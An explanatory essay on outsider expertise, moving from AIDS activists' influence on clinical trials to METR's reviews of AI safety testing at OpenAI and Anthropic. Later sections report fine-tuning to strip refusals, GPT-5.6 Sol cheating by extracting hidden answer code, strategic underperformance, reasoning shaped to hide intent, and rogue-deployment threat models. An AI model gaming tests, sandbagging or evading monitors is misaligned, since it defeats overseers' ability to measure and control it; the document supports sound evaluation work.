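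The activists often started from a protocol, the document that sets out a trial's rules, and worked back to how the drug acted, how the virus copied itself and damaged the immune system, and which committees and companies decided what to test. Medical students learn these things in roughly the opposite order. The activists' method must have left gaps, but it quickly taught them a good deal about the decisions they wanted to influence.

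They also went to scientific conferences and learned from sympathetic doctors and scientists. Douglas Richman, a virologist at the University of California, San Diego, recalled that Harrington's first lecture to trial researchers, on cytomegalovirus, was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. By 1994 Richman considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

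Statisticians were probably the activists' most useful teachers. Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, describes how Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, came across ACT UP at a conference in Montreal in June 1989, where the New York group had brought its own research agenda. She was almost afraid to approach the men in muscle shirts who were handing it out, but she took a copy and soon began writing notes in the margins. Most of them recorded misunderstandings, but in many places she asked why she and her colleagues weren't already doing what the activists proposed. She showed the document to a working group of government statisticians and later invited activists to its meetings, where David Byar, a National Cancer Institute statistician who died of AIDS in 1991, explained the logic of controlled trials until everyone understood it.

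### Clean data

The most technical dispute was about who could enter a trial. Researchers preferred patients who resembled one another, because differences between patients make a drug's effect harder to see. Many protocols therefore excluded anyone whose blood tests fell outside a set range, or who was taking or had taken other drugs. Terry Sutton was going blind from a cytomegalovirus infection, but he could not join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight because he had already tried another drug. His roommate was putting off all treatment to stay eligible for a better trial.

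The activists argued that these rules were bad for science as well as for patients. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who qualified. In 1988 Martin Delaney of Project Inform told a meeting of infectious-disease specialists that patients with no other source of a drug were cheating and even bribing their way into trials. Once in, they pooled their pills to reduce the risk of getting only placebo, or dropped out when they discovered they were on it. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, Delaney had himself taken part in an earlier trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and he thought it was a fair deal.

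Delaney may have overstated the harm from cheating. In a trial of AZT that ended in 1989, blood tests suggested that very few people in the placebo group were secretly taking the drug. Paul Volberding, who led the trial, and his colleagues pointed out that such cheating makes the two groups more alike. Researchers would therefore underestimate a drug's benefit, and in a small trial they could miss it completely.

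The case against narrow entry rules was stronger, and Byar agreed with it. Random assignment should spread patients who take other medicines fairly evenly between the groups, so those medicines will not bias the comparison. Doctors will also prescribe an approved drug to patients with abnormal blood tests, so they need to know beforehand whether such patients can tolerate it. Volberding described a trade-off in which strict rules give a faster answer that may not apply to most patients.

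This disagreement predated AIDS activism. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on clinical trials, distinguished "fastidious" researchers, who wanted uniform patients and clean answers, from "pragmatic" ones, who wanted trials to resemble ordinary medical practice. The distinction reached *AIDS Treatment News*, a newsletter edited by a former computer programmer, through a book on research ethics, and the activists then took the pragmatic side.

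The activists applied the same reasoning to race, sex and drug use. Black and Latino people made up 42% of adult AIDS patients in the United States but only 20% of the subjects in the government's trials. The activists said that admitting more of them would be fairer and would show how the drugs worked in the people who would take them. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, pointed out that patients differ in many ways and that nobody had shown that these were the differences that mattered.

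The activists got much of what they asked for within two years. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, backed a scheme called parallel track, which Jim Eigo and other New York activists had devised. While a promising drug was still in a trial, the scheme would give it free to patients who could not or would not join. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles calling for broader entry rules. In one of them, Byar and other statisticians also asked for patients' organisations to help plan trials. Activists later became full voting members of the committees that oversaw the government's AIDS drug research.

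Few of the new rules were original, since cancer researchers already followed many of them. Byar said colleagues had responded to his article by saying they already knew what was in it. He replied that if they did, they weren't using it.

### Giving way on placebos

The activists changed their minds about placebos more than the researchers did. In 1988 ACT UP members wrote that it was unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. One alternative was to compare patients on a new drug with similar patients from the past. Bruce Burlington, an FDA official, pointed out that doctors had become much better at diagnosing and caring for people with HIV, so patients on a new drug might outlive earlier patients even if the drug did nothing. Byar added that a short trial with a placebo was sometimes in the patients' interest because it was the quickest way to get a useful answer.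 By 1991 Eigo accepted this for some cases. By the mid-1990s nearly all the treatment activists supported placebos where no effective treatment existed.

Delaney learned a similar lesson by running a trial himself. In 1989 Project Inform gave the drug Compound Q to 42 people in three cities, with no placebo group. Two of them went into comas. Delaney presented cautiously hopeful results at an international conference the next year. He defended the study's "real-world" conditions but admitted that getting answers took much longer than he had thought.

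This education caused conflict within the movement. Some activists complained that their leaders had lost touch with ordinary patients and become enamored of science. One study of ACT UP in New York described a gap between "lay expert" and "lay lay" members. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who went on to medical school, said she had represented activists, who were only some of the people with AIDS. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the leaders in any fundamental way. On placebos, at least, the simpler explanation for the leaders' position is that they had heard a good argument.

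### Why the researchers listened

Epstein regards learning the language as the activists' most important step, but he gives several other reasons for their success. They persuaded researchers that they spoke for patients. They combined moral arguments with scientific ones, as they did over race and sex, and joined disputes in which some scientists already agreed with them. They brought more than a thousand demonstrators to the FDA in 1988 and again to the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Researchers could not run a trial unless enough patients enrolled and followed the rules, and the activists could encourage or discourage both. It also helped that most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men from communities that already had their own organisations and newspapers.

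About fifty activists came to a hearing before Louis Lasagna, who chaired a government review of drug approval in 1989. They dangled their watches to show that time was running out. They also seemed to have read everything he had ever written, and quoted whatever suited them.

Collins and Evans think interactional expertise played an important part in the outcome, and note that Epstein gives it less weight. Collins and colleagues reply by distinguishing political framing, which settles what questions experts should work on and which come first, from technical formulation, which settles what kinds of knowledge those questions require. They accept that the researchers would not have changed the trials without the protests, but they think that the protests led to a better technical formulation and that Epstein mistakes this for a political reframing.

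The dispute over entry rules supports them. Rebecca Smith, an ACT UP member who worked closely with the statisticians, recalled that they had been making many of the activists' points for years, but that the investigators had not taken their advice despite their expertise and official positions. Being right was evidently not enough without pressure. In the placebo dispute, the activists had slogans and crowds but still gave way once they understood the statistics, so pressure was not enough either.

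Parallel track fits less well, because there the activists also changed the political question. Cooper objected that early access to drugs would slow the trials, and that research which could benefit everyone should come before one patient's wish for treatment. Whether patients would still enrol is a factual question, but how much risk a dying person may choose to take is a political one that skill in trial design cannot answer.

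Interactional expertise also covers only part of what the activists knew. They could predict which trials patients would join and which rules patients would break, and Fauci thought they probably had a better sense than the investigators of which trials would work. This knowledge came from having the disease or living among people who did, not from talking to virologists, and it is closer to the contributory expertise of the Cumbrian sheep farmers. The activists learned the language of medicine, which let them explain this knowledge in terms researchers could use.

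### The farmers, the parents and the president

The sheep farmers had useful knowledge but did not speak the scientists' language, and Collins and colleagues count their exclusion after Chernobyl as a mistake of technical formulation. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, point out that the scientists lost the farmers' trust as well as a chance to improve their models. Local people already had reason to be suspicious because the operators of the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant had not been fully open with them. Someone can reasonably distrust an institution on such grounds without knowing any physics, but that distrust will not tell them how long the contamination will last.

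Like the AIDS activists, the parents in the vaccine dispute had illness in the family, distrusted official reassurances and campaigned hard, with journalists on their side. But they had not spent time among vaccine researchers and so, Collins and Evans argue, could not tell which papers those researchers took seriously.

Another difference, unrelated to fluency, is that the activists' experience bore directly on what patients would put up with in a trial, while the parents' experience could not show what had caused their children's autism. Children usually have their first dose of the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism begin to appear, so some parents would have seen the signs follow the dose even if the vaccine had no effect. The sociologist Brian Wynne nevertheless thought that the parents were right to demand more research. Collins and Evans answer that research money is scarce,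 and that there was no more evidence against the vaccine than against anything else.

In South Africa the bad advice came from eminent scientists, who would have looked to a layman like far better guides to AIDS than a former scriptwriter. Thabo Mbeki, the country's president, refused to distribute antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women, though the drugs would have protected many babies from HIV. Collins and Evans criticise the part that Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis played in this decision. Duesberg was a virologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and Mullis had won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA. Collins and Evans say that both men's contributory expertise was out of date and that neither should have had a say. This describes Duesberg, who had done important work on the family of viruses to which HIV belongs, better than Mullis, whose expertise was in a laboratory technique.

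Mbeki justified his decision by pointing to disputes he had found on the internet, which he took as proof that scientists disagreed about the drugs. Martin Weinel, who has written with Collins and Evans, argues that a social scientist familiar with HIV research in the late 1990s could have told him there was no real controversy. Collins and colleagues hold that a government may reject scientific advice as long as it does not misrepresent how far scientists agree. By their standard, Mbeki could have openly refused the drugs on his own responsibility, but he should not have justified the refusal by claiming that the science was unsettled.

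### How wide the definition should be

The AIDS activists are the best example for Plaisance and Kennedy, who prefer the looser wording "interact interestingly". They suspect that the activists would have failed an imitation game, because they were critical of the medical establishment and did not talk like people with scientific training. Collins, by contrast, already resembled the physicists he studied because he had a doctorate and a university post. Plaisance and Kennedy argue that if expertise is judged by passing the game, specialists will tend to ignore the outsiders who have something new to tell them. Their definition is still stricter than "interact interestingly" suggests, since they expect the outsider to have spent time among specialists, know the key concepts and speak the language.

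Collins and Evans reply that an imagined game is enough. They ask how anyone can tell whether a person really speaks the language, when many anti-vaccine campaigners are sure they do.

Brenda Lein went to meetings with a mohawk, seven earrings in one ear and a ratty jacket, and could see researchers dismissing her as a street activist who knew nothing. They often changed their minds when she spoke. In a written game with marks of style edited out, the judges would not have seen what she looked like, so she might have had a fairer hearing than she got in person. Her opinions could still have identified her as an activist, as Plaisance and Kennedy fear.

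The wider definition does not help much with the other three cases. The sheep farmers could not talk like radiation scientists, so they don't even meet Plaisance and Kennedy's conditions, but they deserved a hearing because of what they knew about sheep. The parents interested journalists, so whether the definition excludes them depends on who decides what is interesting. Duesberg could no doubt have held an interesting conversation with any virologist. We can keep the stricter definition as long as nobody treats interactional expertise as the only good reason to listen to an outsider.

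Another critic, Mads Goddiksen, doubted in 2014 that the line between interactional and contributory expertise was clear, since an outsider whose suggestion in conversation solves the specialists' problem has arguably contributed. A reviewer for American Scientist had similarly asked in 2008 whether technicians, outside critics and grant panels count as contributors to a discovery. Goddiksen suggested that contributory experts are those whose work would entitle them to authorship of a scientific paper.

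Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, found this test promising. Duarte had studied scientists who reconstruct past climates from mud cores drilled from the seabed. The people who could interpret the results became authors, but the technicians who washed the cores and prepared the samples did not. However, managers of large projects may also pass the test, even though their expertise is mainly interactional.

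It would also include some of the activists. In 1992 Rebecca Smith was the first author of a journal article calling for very large, simple randomised trials of HIV treatments, and her co-authors included established trial researchers. Delaney had by then run a trial of his own. The activists are weak evidence for how far a person can get through talk alone, because several of them ended up contributing to the research.

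Goddiksen also argued that a person could gain basic interactional expertise from published sources, without meeting any specialists. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte agree that beginners can learn a lot from courses, exercises and one another, but they insist that anything beyond that requires immersion. Harrington's reading enabled him to lecture specialists on cytomegalovirus, but the lecture was inaccurate.

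## METR's review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, it asked three outside reviewers to criticise safety experiments that it had run and thought few outsiders could have run. One was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Unlike the AIDS activists, who had to learn the language of clinical trials before they could criticise them, METR's staff already knew the language of AI testing. But they had only a few weeks and saw only the material OpenAI gave them.

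### Playing the attacker

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a dangerous user or tighten the safeguards, but it cannot do either once other people have the weights. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to decline dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that by training the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which did not show how the model would behave after someone altered it.

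OpenAI therefore tried to do what a capable attacker would do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

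They wanted to know whether the altered model would come close to a threshold called High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model did slightly better than o3 once and worse every other time, and in cybersecurity it did no better. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High.

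A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their effort might not have been enough, because their training sets were fairly small and the tools they gave the model were simple. The reviewers had to judge whether the effort was good enough and suggest how to improve it.

### Documents, a meeting and a deadline

METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The results in the draft came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, so there was still time to change the experiments on gpt-oss. METR and the other reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names the others as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and gives the length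 of the meeting as one hour. An hour is long enough for people who already speak the field's technical language to clear up points in a document, but too short for anyone to learn that language.

OpenAI also required the reviewers' recommendations to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This probably ruled out paying experts to write much larger training sets, the obvious remedy for small ones. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing its weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider what someone with more resources than the imaginary attacker might achieve.

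METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It later counted how many OpenAI had implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent | Urgent and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The urgent recommendations were:

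- to check that ProtocolQA, one of the biology benchmarks, gave robust results;
- to train the model on data more like ProtocolQA;
- to plot how scores changed when the model used more computing power to answer;
- to spell out how much computing power, skill and data a poorly resourced attacker was supposed to have;
- to report how often the model refused before and after the extra training, and separate refusals from failures of ability;
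- to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and a reason for including ProtocolQA among them.

### Eight or nine

METR reports that, according to the model card, OpenAI incorporated nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's table shows eight. The most likely explanation is that the two disagree about the request for clear criteria. OpenAI lists it as implemented because it clarified the paper's wording and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR classifies it as partially addressed because OpenAI still had not published what would qualify a model as High.

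This explanation can't be confirmed from the model card, because OpenAI gives no separate figure for METR there. OpenAI reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, six of them urgent, then the other reviewers made five, and at most 11 recommendations could have been urgent, one fewer than OpenAI counted. Perhaps someone split or merged a few items.

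The number of recommendations adopted is a crude measure of a review, since a recommendation to reword a paragraph counts as much as one to retest every model. OpenAI also explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations, none of which matches any of METR's six. One reviewer wanted ProtocolQA dropped from the criteria because it captured real-world risk imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the benchmark had limits, but that nothing else in the assessment measured the same thing.

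### What the reviewers had to know

The recommendation about training data comes closest to needing contributory expertise. Models tend to improve most on tasks that resemble those they were trained on, so if OpenAI's training examples were too unlike the test, a poor score might show only that OpenAI had chosen the wrong examples. An outsider could learn this rule by talking to people who fine-tune models. Judging from a written description whether a particular set of examples is too unlike the test, or whether a better set could be ready in 14 working days, is harder, and someone who had done such training would probably guess better. OpenAI added more suitable data and the model still fell short of human experts on ProtocolQA, so METR's advice removed one reason to doubt the conclusion without changing it.

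Checking ProtocolQA required a different kind of knowledge. METR had noticed that o3, which was already close to the High threshold, beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model's classification might therefore depend on this one benchmark, so a fault in it would matter more than one in the others. A reviewer can reason this way without ever having trained a model. Collins reasoned in much the same way about power recycling. But the reviewer must know what can make benchmark scores misleading, for instance when a model has already seen the questions during training.

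An earlier version of ProtocolQA had a fault that made models look more capable than they were. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version and added a similar test with questions that were not available online. Refusals can instead make models look less capable than they are. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it declined to answer, and a reader who saw only the score might have thought the model lacked the knowledge.

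The request for clear criteria required the least technical knowledge. A reviewer needed to know only that testers should decide in advance which results would count as dangerous, a principle familiar to any clinical-trial statistician. Yet OpenAI met this request less fully than METR's other urgent requests. It first answered that it classified models through "a holistic process" that considered test results, threat models and safeguards. This was consistent with its Preparedness Framework, which allows for overall judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", meaning criteria fixed in advance, for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

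METR proposed a compromise for companies that need to revise their thresholds as new benchmarks appear. These companies could show the revised thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. Otherwise, a reviewer can judge whether a score is reliable but not whether it is too high.

Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and has since joined METR, noticed the same gap. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he approved of the outside review and thought OpenAI had chosen reasonable experts. But he could not tell what they thought of the overall interpretation of the results, and he did not accept that the tests ruled out High capability in biology. He guessed that there was perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and a 35% chance that o3 would. He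 tentatively supported the release anyway. If OpenAI had misjudged o3, the fact that gpt-oss scored below it would be much less reassuring.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post who had worked in a biology laboratory pointed out that many of the skills involved are tacit, so written tests measure only some of them. Disclosing the thresholds would not solve this problem. Judging how much it matters takes experience of laboratory biology, which an excellent reviewer of AI training may not have.

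### Why OpenAI chose review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outside assessors. In an independent evaluation, assessors apply their own methods to an early version of a model, sometimes with its safeguards removed or its written reasoning visible. OpenAI arranged several of these for GPT-5. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic problems from their field and record how much it helped, which can reveal practical points that a fixed set of questions misses. In a methodology review, assessors examine how the company ran its tests and interpreted the results. OpenAI favours methodology reviews where an outsider could not practicably run the test, or where no outside test exists yet.

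OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss because the experiments needed infrastructure and technical expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". This is a fair reason. If an outsider with weaker training software had failed to make the model dangerous, that would probably have shown little about the worst case, in which someone has software like OpenAI's. The reviewers' time was therefore better spent checking OpenAI's own work.

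But that argument is about the training, and outsiders can test a model that somebody else has trained. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the altered model. SecureBio ran its own biology tests and found the model generally more capable than an unaltered version of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but less reliable than o3. A company could let outsiders do more of this testing without giving them the means to repeat the training.

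The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier laboratories, also distinguishes review from replication in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In a methodology review, reviewers examine whether a test measures what it is supposed to, without running it again. They need to understand both the science of testing and the danger in question. The Forum advises bringing them in early, as OpenAI did, while the design can still change. It also warns that they cannot catch implementation mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. Replication can expose such mistakes, but it costs more and may require the company to share secrets.

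A badly chosen training setting would make the altered model score lower than it should, even if the paper described a sensible method. In response to one recommendation, OpenAI reported that it had consulted its own researchers about the best settings and changed them where necessary. An outsider could think to ask for this, but would have to rely on OpenAI's report of the result.

### Reviewers see what they are shown

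METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. When discussing OpenAI's response on clear criteria, METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. Readers therefore lack some of the evidence on the point where METR and OpenAI disagreed.

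Money is less of a concern here. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find, but METR accepts no funding from AI companies. It does use large amounts of free access to their models.

A review can go deeper if the reviewers may ask for more than the company first offers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR asked how much pressure training had put on the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic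 investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR didn't need access to the training software for this, but it needed to know why the answer mattered. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers. It completed only one interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Good questions can prompt a company to find its own mistakes, but they are less useful for catching an error that the company repeats in good faith.

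METR has since done this kind of review regularly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the same model automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and it judged the evidence in the report inadequate. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because its own tests of the model supported it. METR could find the flaws by reading the report, but it needed other evidence to decide whether the conclusion was true.

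### How much doing lies behind the judging

METR could not have repeated OpenAI's training on the same terms, yet the recommendations in its gpt-oss review led OpenAI to improve the data, the tests and the reporting. Many of METR's staff have trained models themselves, though, so the review is a less clear example than the tennis coach of people judging work they could not do. In April 2026 METR reported fine-tuning four reasoning models to see whether they would get better at following instructions about how to write out their reasoning. An earlier METR job advert listed a significant role in training a large model as one example of suitable experience. In a more recent advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR says it carried out the first evaluations of catastrophic AI risk to use fine-tuning.

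Training a model on a small data set is similar enough to running OpenAI's experiments to provide referred expertise. The review therefore shows that people can usefully judge an experiment they have not run, but it does not show whether they could do so with no experience of similar work. Collins and colleagues left a related question unsettled when they could not decide how to classify peer reviewers.

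Someone with interactional expertise alone could probably have made most of the urgent recommendations. Asking for refusals to be separated from failures, or noticing that a conclusion depends on one benchmark, requires knowing how testers argue and how their tests go wrong. Practical experience would have helped most with the advice on training data, and even more if reviewers could watch the training or repeat part of it.

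METR's most serious difficulty was that OpenAI withheld its thresholds. METR knew what to ask for and asked twice, but it could not require an answer, and OpenAI had excluded the release decision from the review.

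## METR's risk assessment of four AI companies

When METR reviewed the gpt-oss experiments, its staff judged tests that OpenAI had run. More often they run the tests themselves, and in 2026 they also began to study how AI companies use their most capable models internally. METR's evaluators have contributory expertise in testing models because they do it all the time. But they do not work at the companies, so to learn how staff there use and supervise a model, they have to ask, read internal documents or observe the work in person. METR both tested models and studied their internal use for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

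### Getting a model to do its best

A badly run test understates what a model could do for someone who set it up properly. Evaluators usually test models as agents, connecting them to software, called a harness or scaffold, that lets them run commands and see the results. If the harness cuts off the output of a long program or presents a tool in an unfamiliar format, the model can fail at something well within its abilities. Too tight a limit on computing power has the same effect. The model may also refuse because of its safety training, or do badly on purpose, which METR calls strategic underperformance.

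To elicit a model's best performance, an evaluator reads transcripts of failed runs, guesses the cause, changes the harness or the instructions and tries again. Anyone could learn the usual causes in an afternoon's conversation, but it is harder to recognise which one explains a failure in a very long transcript. It is also harder to know when to stop, since nobody can rule out that a better set-up would have raised the score. Evaluators get better at both by seeing how many different models fail.

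They can do this without working for the developer, and sometimes without its help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations published since 2023. METR carried out 12 in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. All three were of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

A developer can still save evaluators a lot of guesswork, because it knows which harness suits the model and whether its own staff got much higher scores. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI what it called an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the answers made the evaluators more confident that their measurements were not misleading. They also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped them decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.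 When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year, it again relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation, the pressures of training and how capable the company expected the model to be.

### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version and to a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer restrictions. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, sent a guide to setting up its Codex coding harness, and updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had written for the Frontier Risk Report. Each of these helps with a different problem in eliciting the model's abilities. For example, the guide makes METR less likely to use a clumsy harness, and the version with fewer restrictions helps METR distinguish refusals from inability.

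METR meant to measure Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, this is the time a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. It is not the time for which the agent can keep running. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In outline, the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

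*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. To find *h*, evaluators need some tasks long enough for the agent to fail often. If it succeeds at nearly everything, the data put a floor under *h* but hardly any ceiling on it.

Sol's cheating made this difficult. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

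| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

None of the three ways of scoring attempts that involve cheating is satisfactory. Counting them as failures can make the model look too weak, because it might have completed the task without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the rate of cheating depends on the wording of the instructions, so another laboratory's testers could have got a different rate from the same model.

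METR declined to treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. A less practised tester could have run the same software, missed the cheating and published the largest figure. METR needed skill to recognise that its own test had stopped working, because it had to read closely what the model had done and judge what each task allowed.

After its own measurement failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's employees would have had the same trouble with METR's tasks, so the failure did not reflect a gap in the outsiders' expertise, but it did leave them more dependent on the company's figures.

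In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR called the result preliminary. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

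METR took some reassurance from Sol's misbehaviour because the model cheated openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company. METR thought that worse tendencies would probably have come to light as well. A better-behaved successor might worry METR more, since it could have learned to hide what it was doing. Testing before release cannot distinguish a model that has improved from one that conceals its behaviour better. METR thinks telling them apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

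### Assessing companies instead of models

METR had been making a version of this argument for some time. In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates* index, METR argued that testing before release is an inadequate framework because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The Frontier Risk Report, METR's first attempt at an alternative, assessed whole companies over a fixed period, whether or not they were about to release anything.

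METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, with the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report.

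METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing or giving permission. It organised the evidence under means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt harm) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

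### Measured, told and checked

The three parts of the argument rely on different mixes of evidence, which METR lists in its *Progress Report* (2026). The table sorts the main items by how METR came to know them.

| Part of the argument | What METR measured | What companies told METR | What METR could check this against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and results on eight open-ended challenges | How staff used agents in their work | Its own test results and public evidence of how AI performs in real work |
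| Motive | Cheating by agents in METR's own tests | Incidents inside the companies, and the training processes they used | Published reports of incidents |
| Opportunity | How well models did without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and how misleading their reasoning could be | How the models were built and monitored, and whether training had shaped their reasoning | A three-week placement at one of the four companies |

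METR's evidence was strongest on means, or what the agents were able to do. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, and agents were completing versions that would take a person weeks. They did worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. These findings were consistent with what companies said about agents doing substantial engineering work. If a company had understated its model's abilities, METR would have had a good chance of noticing from its own tests.

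The evidence on motive depended much more on the companies. METR saw for itself in tests that agents faced with hard tasks often cheated or overstepped their instructions. But it also needed to know what agents did during ordinary work, and for that it relied partly on incidents that the companies had noticed and chosen to report. METR said it was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, though that statement would also have been true if a company had missed such an action.

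To assess opportunity, METR could combine information from the companies with its own measurements. The companies supplied information about how their models were built, and METR concluded from it that none of their best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. This matters because a monitor can read written reasoning. METR could also test a consequence of this conclusion, since a model that needs to write out its reasoning should do worse on hard problems when it is not allowed to. METR ran that comparison on four benchmarks.

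METR had no such test for the companies' claim that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider with access only to the finished model would struggle to confirm this. METR had reason to be careful after Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure in 2025. The claim also does not rule out that a company did this by accident. The evaluators knew what to ask and why it mattered, but they lacked the record of the training.

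A good evaluator can also find fault with evidence that is not about models. In its May 2026 review, METR noted that Anthropic had based its February judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR could identify these problems from experience of asking people how much AI helps them, and needed no knowledge of Anthropic to do so.

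### The terms of access

METR was unusually open about the agreement behind the Frontier Risk Report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

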